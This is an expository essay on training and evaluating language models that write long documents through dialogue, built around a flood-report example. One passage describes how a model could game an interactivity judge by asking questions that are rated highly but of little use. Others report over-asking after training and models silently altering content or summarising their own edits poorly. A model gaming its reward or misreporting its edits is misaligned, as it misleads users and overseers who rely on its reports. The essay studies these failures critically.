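| Draft now | The person explains the problem and gets a new draft | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Draft now | The person complains vaguely and gets two new drafts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Draft now | The person accepts the draft as it is | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ask about tone | The person answers clearly and accepts the draft | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
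| Ask about tone | The person answers clearly, then asks for one change | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Ask about tone | The person answers vaguely and needs a second draft | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The average is 0.70 for drafting now and 1.10 for asking, so training makes the question more likely. If the scoring ignored later turns, the draft might score higher. For example, it could get 0.4 for the task and 0.4 from the judge, minus 0.1 for its length, for a total of 0.70. The question would get 0.6 from the judge, minus 0.01 for its length, and nothing for the task because there is no document yet, for a total of 0.59.

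The example also shows a weakness in the formula. Asking scores 0.40 higher, but only 0.10 of that comes from a better document. About 0.27 comes from the interactivity judge, and the rest from the smaller token penalty. A model could therefore raise its reward by asking questions that the judge rates highly but that do little for the document. This is a real possibility because Wu and colleagues instruct their judge to give the top mark only to assistants that ask all the relevant questions.

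### What a short window misses

With a window of two turns, the reward takes into account only the next two turns, although the formula is written for the whole conversation. If the model writes the flood report one chapter per turn, the continuations used to score chapter 3 end at chapter 5. If chapter 3 recommends raising the east wall and chapter 8 budgets for demolishing it, chapter 3 gets the same reward as if the two chapters agreed.

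A longer window would catch this but require more computation. With two candidate replies and three continuations of each, a window of two turns requires up to 12 simulated turns per decision. A window of seven turns, enough to reach chapter 10 from chapter 3, requires up to 42. At about 2,000 tokens per chapter, comparing two versions of one chapter could take about 84,000 tokens. Developers can generate that much text for one decision, but they would have to do it for a great many.

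Another difficulty is getting the reference documents. Wu and colleagues used existing articles, but a developer training a model on flood reports would need a finished report for each simulated official. Rubrics that depend on a reference answer have the same problem.

### Results on simulated document writing

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on documents, code and mathematics. They trained one version to imitate the replies with the highest simulated scores, and another with PPO, using the scores as rewards. They trained other versions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies and needs no separate reward model. Online DPO draws new pairs from the model as it improves.

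For the document task, they took 100 articles from the blogging site Medium. GPT-4o-mini played a person who wanted to write each article. Afterwards, the researchers compared the resulting document with the original:

| Model | Similarity to the article (BLEU) | Tokens written by the model | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Untrained, with instructions to ask questions | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
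| Trained by imitation | 35.2 | 2,210 | 68 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 78 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |

Training improved all three measures. PPO scored highest on document similarity and online DPO on interactivity in conversation. Instructions alone took almost no effort and produced nearly half of PPO's gain in similarity.

The rise in interactivity from 46 to 92 shows that the training worked, but it doesn't establish that people would prefer the conversations. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the scores, and engagement was part of what the training rewarded. The conversations were also short. The model wrote 2,000 tokens in each, about a tenth of the length of the flood report.

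A more useful comparison directly tests the objection to turn-by-turn rewards. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model with immediate rewards, using a judge's helpfulness score, the task score alone, or the task and experience scores together. The versions that looked ahead by one to three turns did better on similarity, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally helped. Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance benefit and cost.

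They also give a programming example in which a simulated person asks for a function to split a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, with arbitrary decisions such as making everything lower case, while the other asks what the person needs. The helpfulness judge rates the code higher because it looks more complete. The look-ahead reward is much higher for the questions, which lead to a correct program.

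Training can also make a model ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues trained a model on their programming task, then tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. Unnecessary questions might irritate an official who has already given the model everything it needs.

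### Similarity to one article

BLEU, the similarity measure, comes from machine translation. It calculates what fraction of a text's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference text, combines the four fractions, and penalises texts that are too short. It doesn't measure whether two texts mean the same thing.

Suppose the reference is "The council should raise the east wall first." BLEU scores "The council should not raise the east wall first" at about 60 out of 100 because most of its word sequences match, even though it gives the opposite advice. "Making the eastern barrier higher is the top priority" scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, though the advice is the same. These errors partly average out over a whole article, but the score still depends more on matching the reference's wording than on sound content.

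A model that wrote a better article than the original would also lose points if it used a different structure. A rise from 32.2 to 38.5 therefore isn't clear evidence that the writing improved, let alone that it improved by 20%.

In this experiment, though, the measure is better justified than usual. The simulated person has the original article and wants something like it, but starts with a vague request. A model can produce a similar document only by finding out what the person wants, so a higher score suggests that it did this better. But the score could also rise because the simulated person passed on distinctive phrases from the article, even though Wu and colleagues told it not to copy the article into the conversation.

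### Other ways to reward a conversation

Zhaolin Gao and colleagues published a related method, REFUEL, in 2024. It picks a point in a simulated conversation, has the model write two replies there, and continues the conversation from each reply to the end. A general reward model scores the results. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies to reflect the difference between the scores. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long conversations.

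Wu and colleagues say that earlier methods, including REFUEL, learn which replies tend to occur in successful conversations and don't estimate what a different reply would have caused. This seems unfair to REFUEL, which also compares two replies from the same point in a conversation. The clearer differences are that CollabLLM stops after a few turns and uses a score designed for the task, while REFUEL continues to the end of the conversation and doesn't need a reference document. Continuing to the end has an obvious advantage for a long report if the reward model can judge the result.

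SWEET-RL, a training method that Yifei Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to avoid simulating new continuations for each reply. An assistant works with a simulated person on a program or a web page. During training, a second model, called a critic, has access to the finished solution, which is hidden from the assistant. The critic learns from complete conversations to score how much each turn contributed, and the assistant trains on those scores. Zhou and colleagues report success rates about 6 percentage points higher than those of other multi-turn methods.

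In the flood example, a critic with access to a finished report could recognise the value of a question about the pump schedule several turns before the answer affected the text. SWEET-RL therefore deals with long conversations more directly than a two-turn window does. But reports are harder to compare with a finished solution than programs and web pages are, and someone still has to supply the solution.

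### Simulated users and real people

All three methods depend on a language model that plays the person, and real people may behave differently. Wu and colleagues try to make their simulated user somewhat realistic by telling it to make vague requests early on, to make occasional spelling mistakes and get some dates wrong, and to put in as little effort as possible. They also tell it to stay focused on its goal and to end the conversation once it is satisfied.

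But the simulated user has the finished article from the beginning, while the official has no finished flood report to consult. The simulated user can reveal its goal gradually, but the goal stays the same, whereas the person with the space-programme essay apparently changed their mind after reading a draft. Real officials might also get bored, answer half of a question, or accept a chapter because they're short of time.

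Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user in both training and testing, so their model may have learned habits that suit GPT-4o-mini in particular, and the test wouldn't reveal this. In their study with people, participants rated short documents written with the trained model more highly than those written with the untrained one, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to human users.

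Tarek Naous and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulated user matters in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). They trained a model on the human side of real chat logs so that it would write as users do. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when an ordinary assistant played the user, but only 57.4% when the trained user model did. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse simulated users, perhaps because training had made them clearer and more cooperative than many users are. Stronger general models may therefore not be enough to make simulated users realistic.

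Imitating people's opening requests looks more promising. Bai and colleagues had a model write 369,000 requests based on examples from people, and combined them with 137,000 requests from their workers. The model they trained learned about equally efficiently from either kind. But an opening request is much easier to imitate than a person's reaction to a draft, which depends on what they know, what they want and how carefully they read.

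A developer could train a simulated user on records of people writing long reports with a model. The simulated user would at least learn how people react to drafts. But those records would include chapters that people approved without noticing a mistake. Someone would still have to read the finished reports carefully to teach an assistant to write good reports rather than ones that get approved.

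## What happens when people and models write in turns

A simulated user can help train a model to ask good questions, but only real people can show whether dialogue gets them a better document. In the two main studies of people and models writing together, the people who judged the documents had also helped write them. Larger studies without people have measured how well models keep track of a task or a document over many turns.

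### Three assistants and 201 writers

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM, the model they had trained to look ahead in simulated conversations, with 201 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person had to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic from a list and answered at least six questions about what they had in mind. They then had at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants, without knowing which. The assistants were Llama 3.1 8B without CollabLLM's training, the same model instructed to ask questions, and CollabLLM.

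Participants rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, then rated the finished document and the whole experience at the end. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner, or about three minutes sooner on a half-hour task. About nine in ten rated their document at least "good" with either of these two assistants, but 56.9% rated it "very good" with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3% with the untrained model.

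Participants' comments help explain the ratings. One complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and its ratings fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges while the other two assistants' ratings rose. The model instructed to ask questions annoyed people by repeating them, and took longer than the other two. CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information it already had.

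This is good evidence that people prefer one kind of conversation to another. It is weaker evidence for writing in dialogue, because all three assistants wrote in dialogue and nobody got a complete document from a single request. Wu and colleagues also told participants not to paste in all their notes at once. That makes the conversations more natural, but it favours an assistant that asks questions, because people had to hold back information they could have put in the first message.

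The documents were also short, ideally 200 to 500 words. At eight exchanges per 500 words, the flood report would take 240 exchanges. Participants were told not to count the merging of text against the assistant, because merging wasn't its job. But testing premise 6, that good turns add up to a good document, requires judging how the pieces fit together.

### Writers and outside readers

Only the writers judged these documents. Mina Lee and colleagues explain why this matters in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022). They point out that any such study has to choose whether to examine the whole process or only the final text, whether the judge is the person who used the model or an outsider, and whether to rate quality or something more personal, such as enjoyment. They had people use four models for five tasks, including summarising and writing metaphors, and found that the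 models that did better without interaction weren't always better to work with.

The writer and an outsider can judge a document differently because they know different things. Suppose the official and the model spend the fourth turn working out why the wall has to come before the pumps. When the official later reads "the council should begin with the east wall", the reason is obvious, but a council member who wasn't in the conversation may find no reason on the page. An outsider may also admire a personal statement that its writer knows to be untrue. And the writer may think better of the same text after a pleasant conversation than after a tedious one.

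Which judgment matters more depends on the document. The flood report is for the council, so an outside reader's verdict should count for more than the official's. For a letter to a friend, the writer's own verdict would probably count for more.

An earlier project, *CoAuthor* (2022), by Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang, recorded 63 writers in 1,445 sessions with versions of GPT-3. Writers could request suggested continuations at any point in a story or essay, then accept, change or ignore them. This gave them much finer control than a chat does. The researchers designed the project to record how people use suggestions, not to test whether the finished texts were better than what a person or a model would write alone.

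### Writing a literature review together

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared joint work with a model working alone. Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the "related work" section of a research paper, which surveys earlier studies. Each person worked with an agent built on GPT-4o. For the writing task, they shared a library of papers and a text editor, and either could edit the text or send a message at any time.

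People rated the result, and the researchers compared it with what an agent produced alone from the original request:

| | Travel plan | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint result preferred to the agent's own | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| Rating of the joint result (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |

The writing task is the one most like the flood report, and it had the lowest figure in every row. With only 50 sessions, the 66% could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 79%. The judges were users of the system, who may have favoured text they had worked on. The agent working alone also had only the original request, so it lacked everything the person mentioned later. This makes the comparison partly unfair to the agent, since the person could have written a fuller request, but drawing out such details is also part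 of the purpose of dialogue.

People mostly preferred the joint text but felt only neutral about the process of writing it. This is less worrying than the reverse, in which people enjoy the process but end up with a worse text. Shao and colleagues explain that participants had strong views on how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. In 32% of their actions, participants worked on the text or the library themselves instead of sending a message. An official who knows the town's flood defences well might have the same experience.

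The researchers also ran the writing task with a simulated user and an automatic grader that scored the text against a rubric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.62 alone to 0.74 in collaboration, and GPT-4o's from 0.58 to 0.66, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.73 to 0.68. In these runs, the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. Without that step, GPT-4o gained almost nothing from collaboration.

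Three of the researchers reviewed the sessions that involved real people and found communication failures in 65% of them, such as agents working without telling the person what they were doing or summarizing their work poorly. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, such as by ignoring earlier feedback. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so these rates are probably out of date.

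In a smaller experiment, professional travel planners and data analysts used both the original system, in which either the person or the agent could act at any time, and a version in which they had to alternate. Satisfaction on the two tasks was 3.95 and 4.25 out of 5 with the original system, and 3.55 on both when they had to alternate. Seventy per cent preferred the original. Each task had a sample of only 20, and neither task was writing. But premise 5 needs pieces small enough to judge rather than strict turns, and a person could just as well interrupt a model halfway through a chapter.

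### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

These studies involved real people but few documents. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated more than 200,000 conversations to test how well models perform when a person reveals what they want bit by bit.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, then the target, and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will answer three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain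 of 12.

GPT-4o-mini played the person and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The 15 tested models wrote code, database queries and software commands, solved mathematics problems, described tables in a sentence, and summarised about 20 documents with citations. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format.

Scores were 39% lower on average when models received the instruction in pieces over several turns. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries. When models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns rather than from the rewording.

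Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best attempts at an instruction got only about 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a full answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on that answer when new information contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones in between. The problem appeared even in conversations of two turns.

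Repeating the instructions helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 when it got the complete instruction and 59 when it got the instruction in pieces. When the person restated everything in a last message, the average was 77, which made up about half of the difference. Because the old answers were still in the conversation, the researchers advise people to have the model list all their requirements, and then to start a new conversation with that list.

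### Adding a part and revising the whole

On a seventh task, by contrast, splitting the input across turns did not hurt either model's performance. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate ten-sentence documents from German. In the split version, each turn supplied two more sentences, and the model translated everything so far. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, against 35.9 when it had the whole document at once.

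The likely reason is that each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, whereas the last message in the snowball problem changes the whole answer. Conversations about the flood report would include both kinds of turn. If the official approves a description of the walls and then asks for one of the pumps, the model can add it and leave the first description unchanged. But if the official mentions in the sixth turn that the council can spend only £2 million, the recommendation, the order of the work and the cost table may all have to change. Premise 6 is therefore much more likely to hold for turns that add something than for turns that change the assumptions behind earlier ones.

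Laban and colleagues left out creative writing and other open-ended tasks because they wanted tasks with established measures. Their simulated person only supplied information and never pointed out a mistake. A real official who noticed that the model had ignored the budget would complain, and that might repair some of the damage. But real people also change their minds and forget to mention things, so the researchers think they underestimated the problem.

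### What newer models do

The average loss fell from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Performance improved most in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same six kinds of task on even newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses are in points, not percentages of the original score, so they aren't comparable with the 39% and 33%. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but didn't lose the least. Summarising, the task most like writing a report, was the most stable of the six, although answers were limited to 1,000 tokens.

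They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models often give different answers to the same input. But in a check on 40 conversations with one small model, replacing the old replies helped far more than running the model again with them intact.

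Removing old replies helped a lot with software commands but made results worse for code, presumably because earlier drafts contained useful work. A long report seems closer to code. The model needs the chapters the official has approved, but not the abandoned plan from the second turn. Li and colleagues don't yet have a way to tell which replies to keep during a conversation.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared several ways of retrieving documents for a model to use. It reports that retrieval improved answers, but that there was still a loss over multiple turns with every method.

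A long conversation isn't harmful in itself, at least for strong models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants can still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94% of its initially correct answers deep into a long conversation, though several open models did far worse. Models seem to have more trouble with revision. On MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, Scale AI found that they were worse at editing earlier versions of their own answers than at following instructions or recalling information. This is a problem for dialogue, since a person who corrects a report is mostly asking for edits.

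### Twenty edits with nobody checking

When a conversation goes wrong in these tests, the final answer is wrong. With a long document, the model can also carry out the request but damage something else in the text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, to measure this.

It covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers and recipes to crystallography files and fiction, with 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks. Measuring damage normally requires a correct version of the edited document, which would be expensive to produce. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. It is then given those files and told to merge them in date order. If it does both steps perfectly, the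 result is the original ledger.

The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all. Each edit took place in a new session with complete instructions, so the model didn't have to handle a long conversation or requirements added later. The model was given a document of a few thousand tokens and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the edit didn't require.

A separate program for each kind of document scored how much of the original survived. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all.

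The table shows the scores of five of the 19 models. The last column shows the score each model would have had after 20 edits if every round trip had destroyed the same share of what remained as the first did.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
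| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

The top three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 kinds of document.

### Why the loss slowed down

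The losses are large, but they grew more slowly than simple compounding would predict. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, compounding would give a score of 72% (0.968 to the tenth power), but the actual score was 80.9%.

One explanation is that the damage was spread unevenly. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% of their remaining content in every round trip and the rest lose nothing. After one round trip, the average share of content kept is 96.8%, as observed. After ten, that quarter have kept about 25% of their content and the others all of it, for an average of 81%. The real pattern is surely messier, but a high average can include a few ruined documents among many intact ones.

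The individual runs fit that picture. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score fell by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips. If every round trip had carried that same risk, independent of the others, 49% of its runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 38% did. These failures accounted for 86% of the model's total loss in score.

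This is a problem for anyone who decides how much to trust a model by checking its early work. The official might find the first four edits flawless, stop looking, and miss the damage in the fifth. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly changed it, which is harder to notice. The official is more likely to notice a missing chapter on pumps than a pump capacity that has changed from 300 to 800 litres a second.

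Longer documents lost more of their content. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% for documents of about 10,000 tokens, which is half the length of the flood report. Removing the unneeded material raised the model's score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, also caused more damage than local edits, and fixing one paragraph of the flood report would be a local edit. The main scores may therefore overstate the damage from ordinary corrections and understate the damage to long reports.

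No person reviewed any of these edits. The test measures delegation, in which someone hands over the work without checking each step, so it can't show what happens in a dialogue where they do check. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* stresses this limit and adds that the scores don't measure user satisfaction or whether the model completed the task. Microsoft also notes that commercial systems often have checks that this test lacked.

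Stronger models have come out since the test, and they would probably score higher. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the two models are 16 months apart. Even so, the results give the official a reason to reread parts of the report that nobody meant to change.

### How much the official has to read

Rereading is expensive. Suppose the official and the model go through ten versions of the flood report, and the model prints the complete text each time. That is 150,000 words, or ten and a half hours of reading at the average speed. The alternatives differ enormously:

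| What the official reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chapters, once each | 15,000 | 1 hour |
| One full version, then 750 changed words in each of nine revisions | 21,750 | 1.5 hours |
| Ten chapters, rereading the whole draft whenever one is added | 82,500 | 5.8 hours |
| Ten full versions | 150,000 | 10.5 hours |

If the model returns a full version at every turn, the official has to read ten times as much as they would for a single report, and will probably skim everything after the second or third version. Premise 5 is plausible only if each turn is short, which depends on what the official has to read as well as on what they asked for.

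Showing only the changes solves most of this, provided an ordinary program finds them by comparing the two versions. A model's summary of its own changes isn't a safe substitute, as the poor summaries in *Collaborative Gym* suggest, and it would be least useful when the model had changed something by accident. A word-by-word comparison would catch the pump capacity that went from 300 to 800. It works less well when the official asks for a new chapter order, because then nearly everything appears to have changed.

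There is little direct evidence that reviewing changes this way produces better long documents. None of the studies above had people review the same report both ways and then counted the mistakes they missed. The nearest result comes from DELEGATE-52, in which Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did slightly worse with the tools than without them, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models could have changed only the relevant lines, but they often rewrote whole files. The setup was basic, and specialised products should be able to do better. Still, giving models the option of making small edits isn't enough, and the software may have to require them.

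A list of changes also leaves out the changes that the model should have made but didn't. Suppose the official asks to move the work on the east wall from this summer to the next. The list shows two altered sentences in the chapter on walls, both correct, and the official approves them in ten seconds. The list omits the chapter on pumps because the model didn't change it. That chapter still recommends that the council switch off the Mill Lane pumps next summer, when the wall was originally due to be finished.

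## When an assistant should ask, outline or write the whole document

When the official moved the work on the east wall, the model could have asked whether the pump work should move too. But a model that asked about every possible consequence of every request would be very tedious to work with, so an assistant needs some way to decide when to ask and when to write.

### Four responses and three requests

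An assistant asked for a long document can write the whole thing, ask questions first, propose an outline for the person to correct, or write one section and pause for comments. It can also combine these, for example by asking who the readers are and then proposing an outline.

Suppose the council wants to write to each of the 600 households behind the east wall about when an inspector will visit. The official supplies the exact wording and a spreadsheet of names, addresses and dates. At 150 words each, the letters total 90,000 words, six times the length of the flood report, and the model should write all of them. The official can read one letter, and a program can check the rest against the spreadsheet. The official has already chosen the words, so a question about tone would waste their time, as would an outline or a pause after the tenth letter. If three households have no date in the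 spreadsheet, the model can write the other 597 letters and list the three with missing dates.

If the official hasn't said who will read the flood report, a model that writes the whole thing at once has to guess, because engineers, council members and residents would each need a different report. The official can answer a question about the audience in a minute or two. An outline can then show the official problems that no question would have raised, such as four planned chapters on walls and none on pumps. Writing one chapter and pausing is less useful at this stage, because a good chapter on the history of the walls reveals little about whether the recommendation will fit the budget.

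Suppose a retired lock-keeper wants help with a memoir. No record shows what happened in her mother's kitchen on the night of a flood sixty years ago, so a model that writes the whole book has to invent most of it. Questions help, but she may remember the smell of the cellar only when she reads a paragraph that gets it wrong. An early outline could push her into telling her life chronologically when she would rather start with the flood. The best response is probably to ask about one scene, write it and pause. She can read a 600-word scene in about two and a half minutes and quickly tell whether it sounds like her.

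### Weighing a question against a wrong draft

A simple rule covers much of this. The assistant should ask when:

chance of misreading the request × cost of redoing and rereading > cost of the question

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong audience for the flood report, a wrong choice costs the official 60 minutes, and a question costs 2 minutes:

0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes, against 2 minutes for the question

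So the model should ask. Given these times, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above about 3% (2 / 60). For the letters, the chance might be 2% and a misreading might take 3 minutes to fix, so a question would save less than four seconds on average.

The question saves 18 minutes only if the answer removes the risk of a misreading. If the answer only reduces that risk from 30% to 10%, the question saves 12 minutes, and if the official answers "anyone who's interested", it saves nothing.

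Nearly all the harm from a wrong draft is the reader's lost time, so a wrong draft does little harm if the official can spot the problem at once. Suppose the first page is plainly meant for engineers, and the official notices this and gets a replacement, losing 4 minutes in total. The expected loss is then 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 minutes, which is less than the question would take, so the model should write the document without asking.

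A wrong assumption takes far more work to fix if it is discovered only in chapter 6, and if the official never notices it, the council may make a bad decision. This is a reason for the model to save its questions for assumptions a reader would probably miss. "Will the pumps be running while the wall is open?" is a better question than "Should the report be formal?", even if the model is less sure about the formality.

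The rule also reverses when the person is away. If the official sends the request at six in the evening for a council meeting at nine the next morning and then goes home, waiting for an answer to a question could leave the council with no report. The model should write the report for the most likely audience and name that audience when it delivers the report. It could also write a version for each likely audience, since the official has to read only one.

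Matters get more complicated when several things are unclear. Take the five unstated facts from the earlier example, such as the audience and the budget, each with a 30% chance of a wrong guess. If one redraft costs 60 minutes however many guesses were wrong, the model can expect these savings:

| What the model asks about | Chance that the report needs redoing | Average time saved | Time spent on questions |
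|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | – | – |
| One of the five facts | 76% | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| All five | 0% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

Asking one question helps little because the model's other four guesses will probably spoil the report anyway. When a request is this vague, it works better for the model to list all its assumptions, or build them into an outline, so the official can correct them all at once.

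The rule's weak point is the 30%, because the model has to estimate its own chance of having misunderstood. If it has misunderstood but is confident in its reading, it will estimate a low chance and skip the question.

For the memoir, the rule is incomplete because it counts the person's time only as something to save. The lock-keeper may enjoy remembering, and the conversation could matter to her as much as the book does.

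### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

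*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one. It describes OpenAI as wanting its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. But OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, a model asked for the flood report would be overstepping if it decided that the council needed only a two-page summary and delivered that instead, however good the summary was.

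A new section of the Spec covers context such as earlier conversations and stored memories. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action could have serious consequences. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The decision rule also supports asking here, because even a small chance of paying a fraudster outweighs the inconvenience of a short question.

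The model should also distinguish what the person said from what it inferred, and follow explicit instructions over inferred preferences. If the official once asked for a two-page summary for the mayor, the model shouldn't conclude that the official always wants two pages.

In another example from KIberblick, a user tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks for a draft to her colleagues, which must not reveal the pregnancy. A similar problem could arise with the flood report if the official has mentioned in confidence that the council won't move anyone out of the east quarter. The model needs this fact to write a useful report, but listing its assumptions on the first page may reveal it to readers. It would be safer to list them in its message to the official rather than in the report.

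Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. If length counts as style, the official's "about 15,000 words" should determine how long the document is. Preferences about content are treated more strictly. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. An official who seems fond of the east wall should still get a fair account of the alternatives.

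Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The bank details are one such example, since almost anyone would ask. A report with five minor uncertainties would be a harder and more useful one. The Spec also describes a goal that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

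Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training. It sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, Anthropic wants Claude to balance a user's immediate requests with other aims.

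The official asked for a 15,000-word flood report, but the larger aim is presumably to help the council make a sound decision. A model that weighs both has a reason to ask about the pump schedule. But emphasizing character leaves more to the model's judgment than a rule about resource-intensive actions does, so it is harder to predict from the general approach when Claude would ask.

### Plans to approve in current products

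Google and OpenAI both sell tools that check with the user before researching a question and writing a long report. In the Gemini app, the user types a request and receives a research plan, which they can edit before clicking to start. The report usually arrives in 5 to 10 minutes, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. The user can leave while the tool works and gets a notification when the report is ready.

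Developers who build Google's research agent into their own software have to switch this checkpoint on, or the agent starts work immediately. Google calls the feature collaborative planning, and Tech Dev Notes (2026) hosts a copy of Google's instructions for it. In Google's example, a developer asks for research on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and gets a plan back. The developer asks for more on how the chips differ from competitors' hardware and less on their history, then approves the revised plan, and the research begins.

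ChatGPT's version combines more of the four responses. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the model may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a plan that the user can change. The user can follow the research and interrupt it to change its focus or sources. The finished report includes a table of contents, links to sources and a history of the model's steps.

These designs make sense under the decision rule because a plan takes perhaps a minute to read, and someone who doesn't care can approve it with one click. But a research plan mainly lists what the tool will look into. The official could see from it that the model had forgotten the pumps, while the clash between the pump work and the wall work would emerge only during the research, if at all. Both tools use dialogue to decide what to write, but once the user approves the plan, they normally deliver the whole report at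 once, so the official still has 15,000 words to review.

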